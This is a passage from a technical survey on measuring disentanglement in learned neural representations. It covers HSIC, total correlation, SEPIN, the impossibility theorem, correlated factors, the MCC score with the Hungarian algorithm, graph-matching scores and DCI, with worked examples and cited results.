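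HSIC's power depends on its kernel, the formula it uses for similarity. With a Gaussian kernel, where similarity falls off smoothly with distance, HSIC is zero in the limit of unlimited data only if the channels are independent. With an inner-product kernel, HSIC reduces to the sum of the squared covariances between the features of the two channels. This version misses the dependence between z and z², as the heatmap does.

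In *Independence Promoted Graph Disentangled Networks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019) added HSIC as a training penalty to IPGDN, a network that sorts neighbours into channels as DisenGCN does. They chose the inner-product kernel and acknowledged that it captures only second-order dependence. A less obvious limitation is that their formula compares coordinates within a node instead of comparing nodes. For each node, it pairs the first number in one channel with the first number in the other, the second with the second, and so on, and squares the covariance of these pairs.

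This penalty can be zero even when two channels have identical content. Suppose that, for every node, one channel holds (p, q, p, q) and another holds (p, p, q, q). Both contain the same two numbers, but their covariance across coordinates is always zero. IPGDN classified papers in three citation graphs more accurately than DisenGCN, by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points, so the penalty may help prediction. But it does not test whether channels are independent, because such a test should use different inputs as the paired observations.

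Total correlation extends mutual information to any number of features:

TC = H(f₁) + … + H(fₙ) − H(f₁, …, fₙ),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Unlike a score for pairs, it detects dependence among three or more features. If two features record independent coin tosses and a third records whether they match, every pair is independent, but the total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

All these measures favour empty features. Two features of pure noise have no mutual information, so they look ideal. Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, designed SEPIN to avoid this. It scores feature i by

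I(x; fᵢ | all other features),

the information about the input x that feature i provides and the others lack. A noise feature scores zero. SEPIN@k averages the k highest scores, and a variant called WSEPIN weights each score by how informative the feature is.

When SEPIN is applied to single features, it penalises the repetition that makes a block bright. Exact copies all score zero, because none adds information beyond the others. A tester who wants to judge channels should therefore treat each channel as one unit, which Do and Tran's definitions allow.

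| Measure, applied to whole channels | Detects z and z² | Detects three-way dependence | Penalises empty channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation between channels (B) | no | no | no |
| HSIC, inner-product kernel | no | no | no |
| HSIC, Gaussian kernel | yes | no, if applied to pairs | no |
| Mutual information | yes | no, if applied to pairs | no |
| Total correlation | yes | yes | no |
| SEPIN | yes | yes | yes |

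None of these measures distinguishes the mixed network from the correct one when the factors are normal. All except SEPIN use only the features, whose joint distribution is the same in both networks. SEPIN also uses the input, but an image that determines z₁ and z₂ also determines their sum and difference, which have the same distribution as the factors, so both networks get the same score. Do and Tran accept that informative, independent features may not be interpretable, and they measure interpretability separately with labelled factors.

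For other distributions, the stronger measures can help. If size and position are each uniform, their sum can be near its maximum only when both are near theirs, so their difference must then be near zero. The sum and difference are therefore dependent, though uncorrelated, and HSIC with a Gaussian kernel would detect the dependence given enough data.

### The impossibility theorem

A different mix escapes detection even when the factors are not normal. This follows from the theorem of Locatello and colleagues that infinitely many invertible functions mix independent factors thoroughly while preserving their joint distribution. The proof builds such a function in four steps:

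1. Replace each factor's value by its percentile. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution.
3. Multiply the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries. Independent standard normal variables keep their joint distribution under this operation, but each output now depends on every input.
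4. Convert the outputs back to percentiles, and then to the factors' original distributions.

Infinitely many matrices are suitable, and each mixes the factors differently. For example, if two factors are uniform between 0 and 1 and step 3 computes the sum and difference, each divided by √2, the factor values (0.9, 0.5) become about (0.82, 0.82). Raising only the second factor to 0.9 gives about (0.97, 0.50), so both outputs change. Yet over the whole data set the outputs are independent and uniform, just like the factors. Putting noisy copies of these outputs in channels A and B therefore recreates the counterexample, and no measure of dependence can detect it.

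Unsupervised disentanglement is therefore impossible without further assumptions, and Locatello and colleagues stress that these must concern both the model and the data. One option is to assume something about how the factors act on the image instead of how their values are distributed. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) develops several versions of this idea. In the simplest, each factor changes its own set of pixels. For example, the factors could be the brightness of two lamps that light separate parts of a scene. If no factor can be split further in the same way and some smoothness conditions hold, any model that reproduces the images and whose feature groups also act on separate pixels will recover the factors. The recovered factors may still differ from the true ones in their order and by an invertible change within each group.

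In the lamp example, this assumption excludes the mixed network, because changing the sum or the difference of the two brightnesses alters both lamps. The assumption requires no labels and works even if the brightnesses are correlated. But it does not apply to the disc, because the disc's size and position affect many of the same pixels.

### Samples and means

Researchers have tested on a large scale whether making features less correlated improves disentanglement. Most of this work uses variational autoencoders (VAEs). For each image, a VAE's encoder computes a mean and a variance for every feature and samples from the corresponding normal distribution. A decoder then reconstructs the image from these samples. Training penalties usually act on the samples, but researchers usually use the means as the representation.

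Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained more than 14,000 VAEs with ten features each, combining six methods, eight image data sets, six penalty strengths and 50 random starts. For each model, they took 10,000 images, fitted a normal distribution to the features and calculated its total correlation. This equals −½ · ln(det R), where R is the features' correlation matrix, so it summarises a correlation heatmap in one number. Two features with a correlation of 0.8 give 0.51, and uncorrelated features give 0.

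For two of the methods, β-VAE and β-TCVAE, a stronger penalty made the samples less correlated but the means substantially more correlated. In many models, the means had a much higher total correlation than the samples. The clearest exception was DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises covariances between the means and kept them low throughout.

Sampling noise can explain why features correlate strongly in their means but weakly in their samples. Suppose the means of two features correlate at 0.9 but have a standard deviation of only 0.1, and sampling adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The samples then correlate at about 0.01. A tester should therefore compute the heatmap from the means or the samples, whichever people will interpret, and state which was used. It also helps to mark features whose means barely vary, because correlation gives them the same weight as the features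 that carry most of the information.

Less correlated features were not reliably better disentangled. Locatello and colleagues compared the total correlation of the samples, and other scores that need no labels, with scores based on the true factors. They found some rank correlations but no clear pattern, and their 2019 study reports similar results for the means. DIP-VAE-I had nearly uncorrelated means, but its disentanglement scores were comparable to those of the other methods, except that it did consistently worse on the interventional robustness score, which measures how much features move in response to factors they should not depend on.

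The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random start accounted for the rest.

### Blocks that come from the design

A network's architecture can produce blocks regardless of what the features represent. DisenGCN and IPGDN both rescale their channels, and this has the strongest effect in small channels. If a channel has only two non-negative features, spread evenly over the quarter circle that the rescaling allows, their correlation is −0.92. Every such channel would show as a bright block even with random weights, so comparison with an untrained network matters most for small channels.

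Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran a related check by removing parts of a network's design. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts people have named, such as "shoes", and then uses them to predict the image's class. In their model, CREAM, each concept has its own group of features. A fixed mask lets a group influence only its own concept and the concepts the designer has linked to it.

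On pictures of clothing, the heatmap of these features was nearly block-diagonal, which the paper's main text describes as "a structural disentanglement across concepts". In an appendix, the researchers compared versions of the model with different parts removed and traced the blocks to the mask between feature groups and concepts. A plausible reason is that when a whole group feeds one concept's prediction, training on that concept's label pushes all the group's features towards the same signal. The heatmap for bird photographs, however, showed no particular structure.

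The same experiments suggest that blocks can coexist with mixed features. The concepts for the clothing pictures did not distinguish every class. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, for example, all had the same concepts. As a result, a classifier given the true concepts reached only 60% accuracy. One version of CREAM kept the mask that produces the blocks but let every concept influence every class, and did not force mutually exclusive concepts to compete. It reached 90.3% accuracy using only its predicted concepts. Its concept features must therefore have carried class information that the true concepts did not contain.

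All these versions were trained on concept labels, so the comparison shows that the mask matters but not whether it would create blocks before training. Running each version with random weights would separate the effect of the mask from the effect of training.

### When the factors are correlated

If the factors are independent, correct channels would be independent too, apart from any noise they share, so strong correlation between channels (a high B) suggests that some channel carries something it should not. If the factors are correlated, correct channels are also correlated, and a high B no longer suggests an error.

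Suppose z₁ and z₂ have a correlation of 0.8, and the correct network again holds noisy copies of each, with noise variance 0.25. Its correlations are 0.8 within channels and 0.8/1.25 = 0.64 between them, so D = 0.16. A mixed network holds noisy copies of the sum and the difference of z₁ and z₂, each rescaled to variance 1 before the same amount of noise is added. Its correlations are 0.8 within channels and 0 between them, so D = 0.8, and the heatmap test scores the mixed network above the correct one.

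Training can also favor features that mix the true factors when those factors are correlated. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of foot length and body height, which tend to rise together although a person can imagine changing either one alone. A VAE normally assumes that its features are independent. The paper proves that when the true factors are dependent, such a model can match the data's distribution perfectly only if its features mix the factors. The proof assumes that a smooth invertible map can turn the factors into independent variables.

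To see what happens in practice, the researchers made one pair of factors correlated in each of five data sets and left the remaining factors independent. Three were based on Shapes3D, one on dSprites and one on MPI3D, which shows a robot arm. They drew the pair (c₁, c₂) with probability proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − α · c₂)² / (2σ²)),

where α matches the ranges of the two factors. A smaller σ keeps the pair closer to a straight line. They used σ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, as a share of the factors' range. For finely spaced values these correspond to correlations of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16.

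The study covered 4,260 models, including 2,880 unsupervised VAEs from the same six methods that Locatello and colleagues had used. On Shapes3D, with σ at 0.2 or 0.4, two features typically encoded both correlated factors. One followed the line along which the factors rise together, and the other followed deviations from that line. The networks had essentially learned the sum and difference from the counterexample.

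The researchers also calculated how hard each pair of factors was to separate in the features. Higher values in the table mean more mixing. Each cell gives the value for the correlated pair, then the median for the other pairs.

| Data set and correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No added correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 / 0.09 | 0.26 / 0.09 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.08 / 0.08 |
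| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.16 / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.13 |
| MPI3D: the arm's two joints | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.15 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and modest on the other two datasets. It did not show up in standard disentanglement scores averaged over all factors, so anyone testing with correlated data should examine the correlated pair of factors separately.

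A little supervision helped considerably. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to fit a linear regression that replaced the two mixed features with estimates of the factors. This reduced the Shapes3D score at σ = 0.2 from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often gave perfect disentanglement scores, even though the training data was still correlated.

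### Conditioning on a known factor

Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) argue in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* that when factors are correlated, channels should be independent only after conditioning on a factor. Among images where the disc has the same size, a correct size channel varies only through noise, so it should be unrelated to the position channel. The two channels should also be unrelated among images where the disc has the same position. This requirement applies even if size and position are correlated in the data as a whole.

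If the factors are dependent, forcing the channels to be unconditionally independent provably loses information about at least one factor. In a linear example with two noisy factors correlated at 0.8, a model fitted to the labels alone explained 91.9% of the factors' variance, but only 87.6% on new data without the correlation, because it had used each factor to help guess the other. Adding unconditional independence reduced these figures to 69.8% and 65.0%. With conditional independence instead, the model explained 90.9% both with and without the correlation.

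A similar benefit appeared on photographs of faces in which being male and smiling were strongly correlated. A classifier trained only on the labels failed on 49% of the rare non-smiling men, compared with 25% for one trained with the conditional requirement.

Funke and colleagues use conditional independence as a training objective, but a tester who knows the factors can also use it as a check. The tester groups the inputs by the value of z₁, calculates the correlations between channels within each group, and repeats the procedure for z₂. In the original counterexample, fixing z₁ leaves only z₂ to vary, which moves channels A and B in opposite directions, so their features correlate at −0.67. Fixing z₂ gives a correlation of +0.67. In the correct network, both correlations are zero. In the version with correlated factors, the mixed network's correlations are −0.47 and +0.47, and the correct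 network's are again zero.

The check therefore detects the mix that every label-free measure missed, but passing it does not prove that the channels separate the factors. If channel A carries both factors and channel B holds only noise, the channels are independent under either condition. The tester also has to confirm that each channel predicts its own factor. For continuous factors, the groups must be narrow, because a factor that still varies within a group can leave some correlation even in a correct network.

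Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, identify a further complication in human movement data. The label "walking" covers both strolling and brisk walking, and some people rarely walk briskly. Among recordings labelled "walking", a good activity channel still distinguishes the two styles, so it remains related to the identity channel. Forcing the two channels to be independent given the label would discard useful information.

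The method conditions on the finer styles, which it finds by clustering while it trains the network. Across seven data sets, it improved accuracy by an average of 7.8% over the best alternative when correlations changed or the test data came from a new source. However, a cluster that merges two styles can retain the hidden correlation. A tester who finds dependence after conditioning should therefore check whether the label groups distinct cases together before concluding that the channels are mixed.

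## Matching one feature to each known factor

When the true factors are known, a tester can correlate each feature with each factor. This distinguishes the two networks whose heatmaps looked identical. In the correct network, each feature correlates with its factor at 0.89, while in the mixed one no correlation exceeds 0.63. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) summarizes these correlations in one number.

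### Computing the score

The calculation has five steps:

1. Run the network on inputs with known factors and drop the dead features.
2. Correlate every feature with every factor.
3. Take absolute values, as for a heatmap.
4. Find the one-to-one assignment of features to factors with the highest total correlation.
5. Average the correlations of the matched pairs.

With n features and n factors, this gives

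MCC = (1/n) · max over p of Σⱼ |corr(yⱼ, zₚ₍ⱼ₎)|,

where p runs over all reorderings of the numbers 1 to n.

Suppose three features have these absolute correlations with three independent factors:

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Feature 2 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Feature 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

A greedy program takes the largest value first (0.90, feature 3 with factor 3), then the largest still available (0.70, feature 1 with factor 1). That leaves feature 2 for factor 2, with a correlation of 0.15, so the average is 0.583. The best assignment matches feature 2 with factor 1 instead, which lowers the correlation for factor 1 by 0.02 but frees feature 1 for factor 2. Its average is (0.68 + 0.65 + 0.90)/3 = 0.743. Taking each factor's highest correlation gives an average of 0.750, but this uses feature 1 twice and ignores feature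 2.

Three features allow only six assignments, so a tester could try them all. Ten features allow 3,628,800. Programs therefore use the Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, or another exact method that reaches the same total. The algorithm converts each correlation r into a cost, 1 − r, and looks for the cheapest assignment. Subtracting the same amount from every cost in a row or column lowers the total of every assignment equally, so the cheapest one stays the cheapest. The algorithm subtracts the smallest cost in each row, then the smallest remaining cost in each column. In the example, this leaves:

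| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Feature 3 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0 |

No entry is negative, so an assignment made up entirely of zeros must have the lowest total. Only one such assignment exists here, the one with the average of 0.743. In larger problems, the zeros may not yet allow a complete assignment, so the algorithm keeps adjusting the rows and columns until they do.

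If there are more features than factors, some features stay unmatched. Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) used software that required equal numbers of each, so in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* they added columns of random noise to the factors and averaged over the real factors only. Assignment programs that accept unequal numbers don't need this padding.

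When there are fewer features than factors, MCC averages only the matched pairs. Joshi and colleagues found that it therefore stays at 1 even when a representation keeps a single factor and loses all the others. Counting each unmatched factor as zero and dividing by the total number of factors avoids this.

### Where the score came from

MCC comes from nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), which aims to recover independent source signals from nonlinear mixtures of them. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) credits the score to Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*. They trained a network to recognise which segment of a time series a data point came from. If the sources vary suitably over time, the network's features are a linear mix of functions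 that each depend on one source, and linear ICA can separate these functions. Their order remains arbitrary, so a test has to pair features with sources before measuring how well they agree.

Several later papers take their definition of the score from *ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020). That paper used the score to compare features with true factors in simulations, and to compare two training runs on images whose factors were unknown.

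Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on nonlinear ICA and on causal representation learning, which also studies how the factors influence one another. MCC was the most common score, used in 25 papers, followed by R² in nine and DCI in two. MCC appeared in 61% of the papers on nonlinear ICA but 29% of those on causal representation learning. Research on disentanglement with VAEs and similar networks has no such standard score. Cao, Nai and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning*, describe the scores used in that research as very diverse.

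### Reading the number

An MCC of 1 means that every factor has its own feature and that the two are exactly proportional, apart from a constant shift. Lower values are harder to interpret, because even features that thoroughly mix the factors score well above zero.

Take two independent factors of equal variance and rotate them by an angle θ. The first feature is then cos θ · z₁ + sin θ · z₂, and the second is −sin θ · z₁ + cos θ · z₂. Up to 45 degrees, the best assignment pairs each feature with the factor of the same number, so MCC equals cos θ:

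| Rotation | MCC | Share of each feature's variance that comes from the wrong factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0% |
| 10° | 0.98 | 3% |
| 20° | 0.94 | 12% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 25% |
| 45° | 0.71 | 50% |

Beyond 45 degrees, the best assignment swaps the pairs and the score rises again. No rotation scores below 0.707, the score for a completely even mix. Someone who expects the scale to start at zero could easily mistake 0.71 for partial success.

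The lowest possible MCC also depends on the number of factors. For a rotation of n independent factors with equal variance, it is never below 1/√n. With four factors, the MCC can reach this limit of 0.5 if each feature is half the sum of all four factors with suitable signs. An MCC of 0.7 is therefore the worst possible result for a rotation of two factors but shows some alignment for four, so scores from data sets with different numbers of factors are not directly comparable.

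*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) introduces UCAD, a method that summarises many measured variables by a few learned factors. The paper compares UCAD's MCC with the score the true factors receive after a random rotation, which mixes them but keeps all their information. Across six simulated settings with three or six factors, the rotated true factors still scored between 0.64 and 0.70. UCAD's best result was 0.93 ± 0.08, against 0.69 ± 0.03 for the rotated factors (± shows the standard deviation over five simulated systems). Its weakest was 0.73 ± 0.13 against 0.68 ± 0.09, which is hardly evidence of separation. Anyone testing with known factors can compute this reference score in a few lines of code. It does not replace a null baseline, which comes from features that carry no information about the factors.

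An average can also hide differences between factors. With two factors, an MCC of 0.5 could mean that both have matched correlations of 0.5, or that one has a correlation of 1 and the other 0. Even a single matched correlation can be ambiguous. A feature correlates with its factor at 0.71 if half its variance comes from another factor, but also if half is pure noise. The full table of correlations distinguishes these cases, because the mixed feature also correlates at 0.71 with the other factor and the noisy one does not. This matters for interpretability because a person can safely label the noisy feature, though its readings are imprecise, while a label on the mixed one would be wrong. A report should therefore include the whole table, or at least the matched values and each feature's highest correlation with any other factor.

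If the data comes from a known linear mix, the tester can examine the mixing directly. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) reports the Amari distance next to MCC. This distance is computed from the product of the estimated unmixing matrix and the true mixing matrix. If recovery is perfect up to order and scale, each row and column of the product has exactly one nonzero entry. In a common version, the tester divides the sum of the absolute values in each row by the largest of them, subtracts 1, and divides by n − 1, where n is the number of factors. The tester then does the same for the columns and averages all the results. The score is 0 for perfect recovery and 1, the worst possible value, for a completely even mix, regardless of the number of factors.

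The same paper also computes MCC within each domain (a source of data with its own distribution) and averages the results. This guards against crediting a feature that only encodes which domain an input came from. In pooled data, such a feature would correlate with any factor whose average differs between domains.

### Choosing the correlation

The steps above don't specify which correlation to use, and this choice determines the recovery class. The usual choice is Pearson correlation, which ignores only shifts, rescalings and flipped signs. Khemakhem and colleagues describe MCC as unaffected by transformations of single components, but with Pearson correlation this is true only for linear transformations.

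Spearman correlation compares ranks, so its magnitude doesn't change when a feature is passed through a function that always rises or always falls. On an interval, these are exactly the continuous functions that are invertible. Ranks therefore suit elementwise recovery, where each feature needs to match its factor only up to an invertible function.

The randomized dependence coefficient (RDC) is less strict about the form of the relation between two variables. It converts both variables to ranks, passes the ranks through many random sine functions, and finds the weighted sums of the results, one for each variable, that correlate most strongly. It can therefore detect relations that rise and then fall.

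A fourth option is to train a small neural network to predict the factor from the feature, then measure how well its predictions match the factor on new data. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024) first pairs features and factors by their ordinary correlations, then trains one network per pair on half the data and correlates its predictions with the true values on the other half. The initial pairing may miss a strong relation that has no linear trend and match the feature to the wrong factor before any network can detect the relation.

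The table compares the four measures for one feature y and one factor z, given unlimited data. In the first four rows, the variable on the right of the equation follows a normal distribution with mean 0, and in the last row, both factors do.

| Relation | Pearson | Spearman | RDC | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y = z³ | 0.77 | 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| y = z² | 0 | 0 | about 1 | 0 |
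| z = y² | 0 | 0 | about 1 | about 1 |
| y = (z + second factor)/√2 | 0.71 | 0.69 | about 0.71 | about 0.71 |

Only the first two rows qualify as elementwise recovery. In the third, the feature loses the factor's sign but still gets the maximum RDC score. In the fourth, the feature determines the factor but also has its own sign, which could encode a second factor. For instance, the feature's magnitude could encode the disc's size while its sign encodes one of two colours, and the small network would still predict size perfectly.

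*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this problem. The researchers trained networks to infer physical constants, such as the strength of a spring, from the movements of simulated objects, and used small networks to score the learned features. In one simulation, their own method learned features that were invertible functions of the constants, while in an ordinary transformer several feature values corresponded to the same value of a constant. Both methods scored well. The researchers noticed the difference by plotting each learned feature against each true constant, a check worth making whenever the measure allows non-monotonic functions.

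In some experiments the choice of measure makes little difference. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) reports Pearson scores and notes that Spearman scores were almost identical. The choice mattered more for Saulus and colleagues when every relation in their simulated systems was nonlinear. Pearson MCC was 0.63, while the RDC version gave 0.70 with 16 measured variables and 0.79 with 64. The higher RDC scores are consistent with features that are nonlinear functions of single factors. However, a more flexible measure tends to give higher scores for mixed features too, so RDC needs its own rotated reference.

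Pearson and Spearman correlations are unreliable for factors whose values have no order. Suppose a data set codes three equally common shapes as 1, 2 and 3, and a feature is 1 for the second shape and 0 for the others. The feature identifies that shape perfectly, but both of its correlations with the code are zero. Splitting the factor into yes-or-no variables, one per shape, fixes this. A factor spread over several features, such as an angle stored as its sine and cosine, also scores too low and needs a different kind of test.

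### One name for several computations

Papers that report an MCC may have changed the matching as well as the correlation. Baumgartner and colleagues, for example, use the abbreviation for a "mean-max correlation coefficient". They train a small network for every pair of feature and factor, find the highest R² for each factor, and average these values. Two factors can therefore be matched to the same feature. In the disc example, the feature that stores 32 × size + position would get a perfect score on its own, given a flexible enough network, because it determines both factors.

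Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, also let factors share features. They first split concepts with several values into yes-or-no variables. For each concept, they then pick the feature with the highest absolute correlation on training data and measure its correlation on test data in which the concepts are unrelated. Choosing the feature on one data set and scoring it on another is good practice for any version, because the best match in a sample is partly due to luck. *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) describes the same precaution for one-to-one matching.

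That paper also distinguishes "strong" MCC, the standard version, from "weak" MCC, which first aligns the two sets of variables by canonical correlation analysis. It finds the linear combinations of each set that correlate most strongly with those of the other. *I Don't Need u* (2021) uses both versions to compare training runs. An invertible linear mix doesn't lower weak MCC, so the 45-degree rotation that scores 0.71 on strong MCC scores 1 on weak MCC. A high weak MCC therefore gives no reason to label individual features.

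These differences are large enough to reverse a comparison between papers. For the three features in the worked example, one-to-one matching gives 0.743 and taking each factor's maximum gives 0.750. If the relations are linear, averaging each factor's highest R² gives (0.49 + 0.42 + 0.81)/3, or 0.574.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders* states that MCC ≤ R ≤ R², where R is the correlation between a factor and its best linear prediction from all features. The first inequality is correct, but the second is backwards, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never increases it. A feature that correlates with its factor at 0.9 explains only 81% of the factor's variance, so an MCC above R² doesn't indicate an error.

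In *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use MCC and R² to support different claims. They report MCC on simulated data where their theory guarantees recovery of each factor separately. On data where it guarantees only approximate recovery of the factors as a set, they align the features with the factors and report R². Reporting the scores this way makes clear which kind of recovery each one supports.

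### Matching graphs instead of numbers

A learned factor can also be a whole graph, like the weighted factor graphs that FactorGCN produces. Yang and colleagues could not correlate these graphs with single known numbers, so they developed two new scores.

The first, GED_E, counts how many edges must be added or removed to turn a learned graph into a true one. For each pair of graphs, the count includes only the strongest learned edges, as many as the true graph has. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the matching with the fewest edits. Lower scores are better.

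Unlike MCC, which uses one matching for the whole data set, GED_E finds a new matching for every sample. A network could therefore score well on GED_E even if its first factor graph held a tree in one sample and a different shape in the next. The second score, C-Score, checks whether the matching stays the same across samples. For each true graph, it finds the learned factor graph that matches it most often and records the share of samples in which the two match. The average of these shares is 1 if every true graph always matches the same learned factor graph.

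Yang and colleagues tested both scores on their merged shapes and on ZINC, a collection of molecules in which atoms are the nodes and chemical bonds are the edges. They hid the bond types during training and used them as the true factor graphs. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Data | Network | GED_E (lower is better) | C-Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged shapes | GAT | 12.59 ± 3.00 | 0.288 ± 0.064 |
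| Merged shapes | GAT with FactorGCN's extra classifier | 12.35 ± 3.86 | 0.274 ± 0.065 |
| Merged shapes | DisenGCN | 10.54 ± 4.35 | 0.367 ± 0.026 |
| Merged shapes | FactorGCN | 10.59 ± 4.37 | 0.532 ± 0.044 |
| Merged shapes | random graphs | 32.09 ± 4.85 | 0.315 ± 0.002 |
| ZINC | GAT | 15.46 ± 6.06 | 0.309 ± 0.013 |
| ZINC | DisenGCN | 14.14 ± 6.19 | 0.342 ± 0.034 |
| ZINC | FactorGCN | 12.72 ± 5.34 | 0.441 ± 0.012 |

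On edit distance, DisenGCN and FactorGCN are tied for the merged shapes, because their means differ by only 0.05 and the standard deviations are above 4. FactorGCN has a lower mean on ZINC, but that difference is also much smaller than the spread. But FactorGCN does better on consistency, leading DisenGCN by 0.165 on the shapes and 0.099 on ZINC. Both differences are several times FactorGCN's standard deviation.

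GAT's results show why a tester needs both scores. Its graphs are far closer to the true ones than random graphs are, but its C-Score of 0.288 is below the random value of 0.315. The gap is smaller than GAT's standard deviation, which suggests that its matches are no more consistent than chance. This could happen if each shape appeared in different factor graphs from sample to sample, or if the factor graphs were so alike that tiny differences decided the matching. Either way, a tester could not give a factor graph a label that holds across samples. Adding FactorGCN's extra classifier did not help GAT.

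The random value is above 0.25, the share expected from picking one of four graphs blindly, because C-Score uses whichever match turns out to be most frequent. FactorGCN's 0.532 is clearly better than random but still far from 1. On average, a true graph is matched with its usual partner in only about half of the samples, so a label based on that partner would be wrong almost as often as right. This is much weaker support for disentanglement than the blocks in FactorGCN's heatmap seemed to offer.

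The random baseline for the edit distance is fairer if it splits the input's own edges at random. A graph of 15 nodes has 105 possible edges, and a network that only reweights its input's edges excludes many wrong ones from the start, so random graphs drawn from all 105 would be easy to beat. A tester can also fix the matching on one half of the samples and count edits on the other half. The edit distance then rises whenever a shape moves to a different factor graph, so it measures both accuracy and consistency.

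## Scoring factors that spread over several features

An angle stored as its sine and cosine scores too low on MCC, which can pair the angle with only one of the two features. If the program records angles from 0 to 360 degrees and uses all of them equally often, the angle correlates at 0.78 in absolute value with the sine and at zero with the cosine. The score also depends on which direction the program sets as zero. Moving the zero point by 45 degrees lowers the best correlation to 0.55 without any change to the images or the network.

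A fairer test lets a predictor use all the features at once and then works out which ones it relied on.

### DCI step by step

The best-known score of this kind is DCI, by Eastwood and Williams, which measures disentanglement, completeness and informativeness separately. With K factors and L features, the calculation has seven steps:

1. For each factor, train a predictor that takes all L features as input.
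2. Work out how much each feature contributed. R(i,j) is the importance of feature i for predicting factor j. Importances are never negative, and for each factor they add up to 1.
3. Divide each feature's importances by their sum, which gives its shares p(i,1) to p(i,K).
4. Compute each feature's disentanglement from the entropy of its shares: Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ p(i,j) · log p(i,j), with logarithms to base K.
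5. Average these values, weighting each feature by the sum of its importances divided by K.
6. For completeness, compute Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ R(i,j) · log R(i,j) for each factor, with logarithms to base L, and take the plain average.
7. For informativeness, subtract each predictor's error on new data from 1 and average over the factors.

A share of zero adds nothing to the sums. Both entropy scores are 1 when all the importance is in one place and 0 when it is spread evenly.

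Suppose two features have these importances for the disc's size and position:

| | Size | Position | Shares | Disentanglement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.00 | 0.11 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Feature 2 | 0.00 | 0.89 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.44 |

Feature 2 is important only for predicting position, so it scores 1. Nine tenths of feature 1's importance is for size and one tenth is for position, which lowers its score to 0.53. The unweighted average of the two scores is 0.77. DCI weights each feature by its share of the total importance, which gives 0.74 because feature 1 has the larger share. Completeness is 1 for size and 0.50 for position, an average of 0.75.

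The weights keep dead features from affecting the average, but they also hide the scores of features that matter little overall. The individual feature scores are therefore more useful for interpretation than the average.

The average also depends on how many factors the tester lists. A feature that serves two factors equally scores 0 if the tester lists only two, but 1 − log₈ 2 = 0.67 if the tester lists eight. With eight factors, a disentanglement score of 0.67 could come from a network in which every feature mixes two factors.

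Step 2 requires a measure of each feature's importance, and the original paper offers two. The first uses a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and treats the size of each weight as the feature's importance. The second uses a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each split the data by one feature at a time, and adds up how much the splits on each feature improve the prediction. For neural networks, Eastwood and colleagues suggest SAGE, which scores a feature by how much adding it to different sets of other features improves accuracy on average.

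The choice of regression model affects the completeness score when an angle is stored as a sine and a cosine. Carbonneau and colleagues stored four angles this way, giving eight features. With a random forest, disentanglement and informativeness were both 1.0 and completeness was 0.7, close to the 0.67 expected when two of eight features are equally important. With a lasso, completeness was 1.0, which is wrong because each angle is spread over two features. A linear fit to the angle relies mostly on the sine, so the cosine gets hardly any weight. The same error occurred with the lasso when each angle appeared as two or four identical copies, because the lasso penalty favours keeping one copy and discarding the rest.

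### R² and the mutual information gap

For continuous factors, testers usually report the informativeness part as

R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − mean of z)²,

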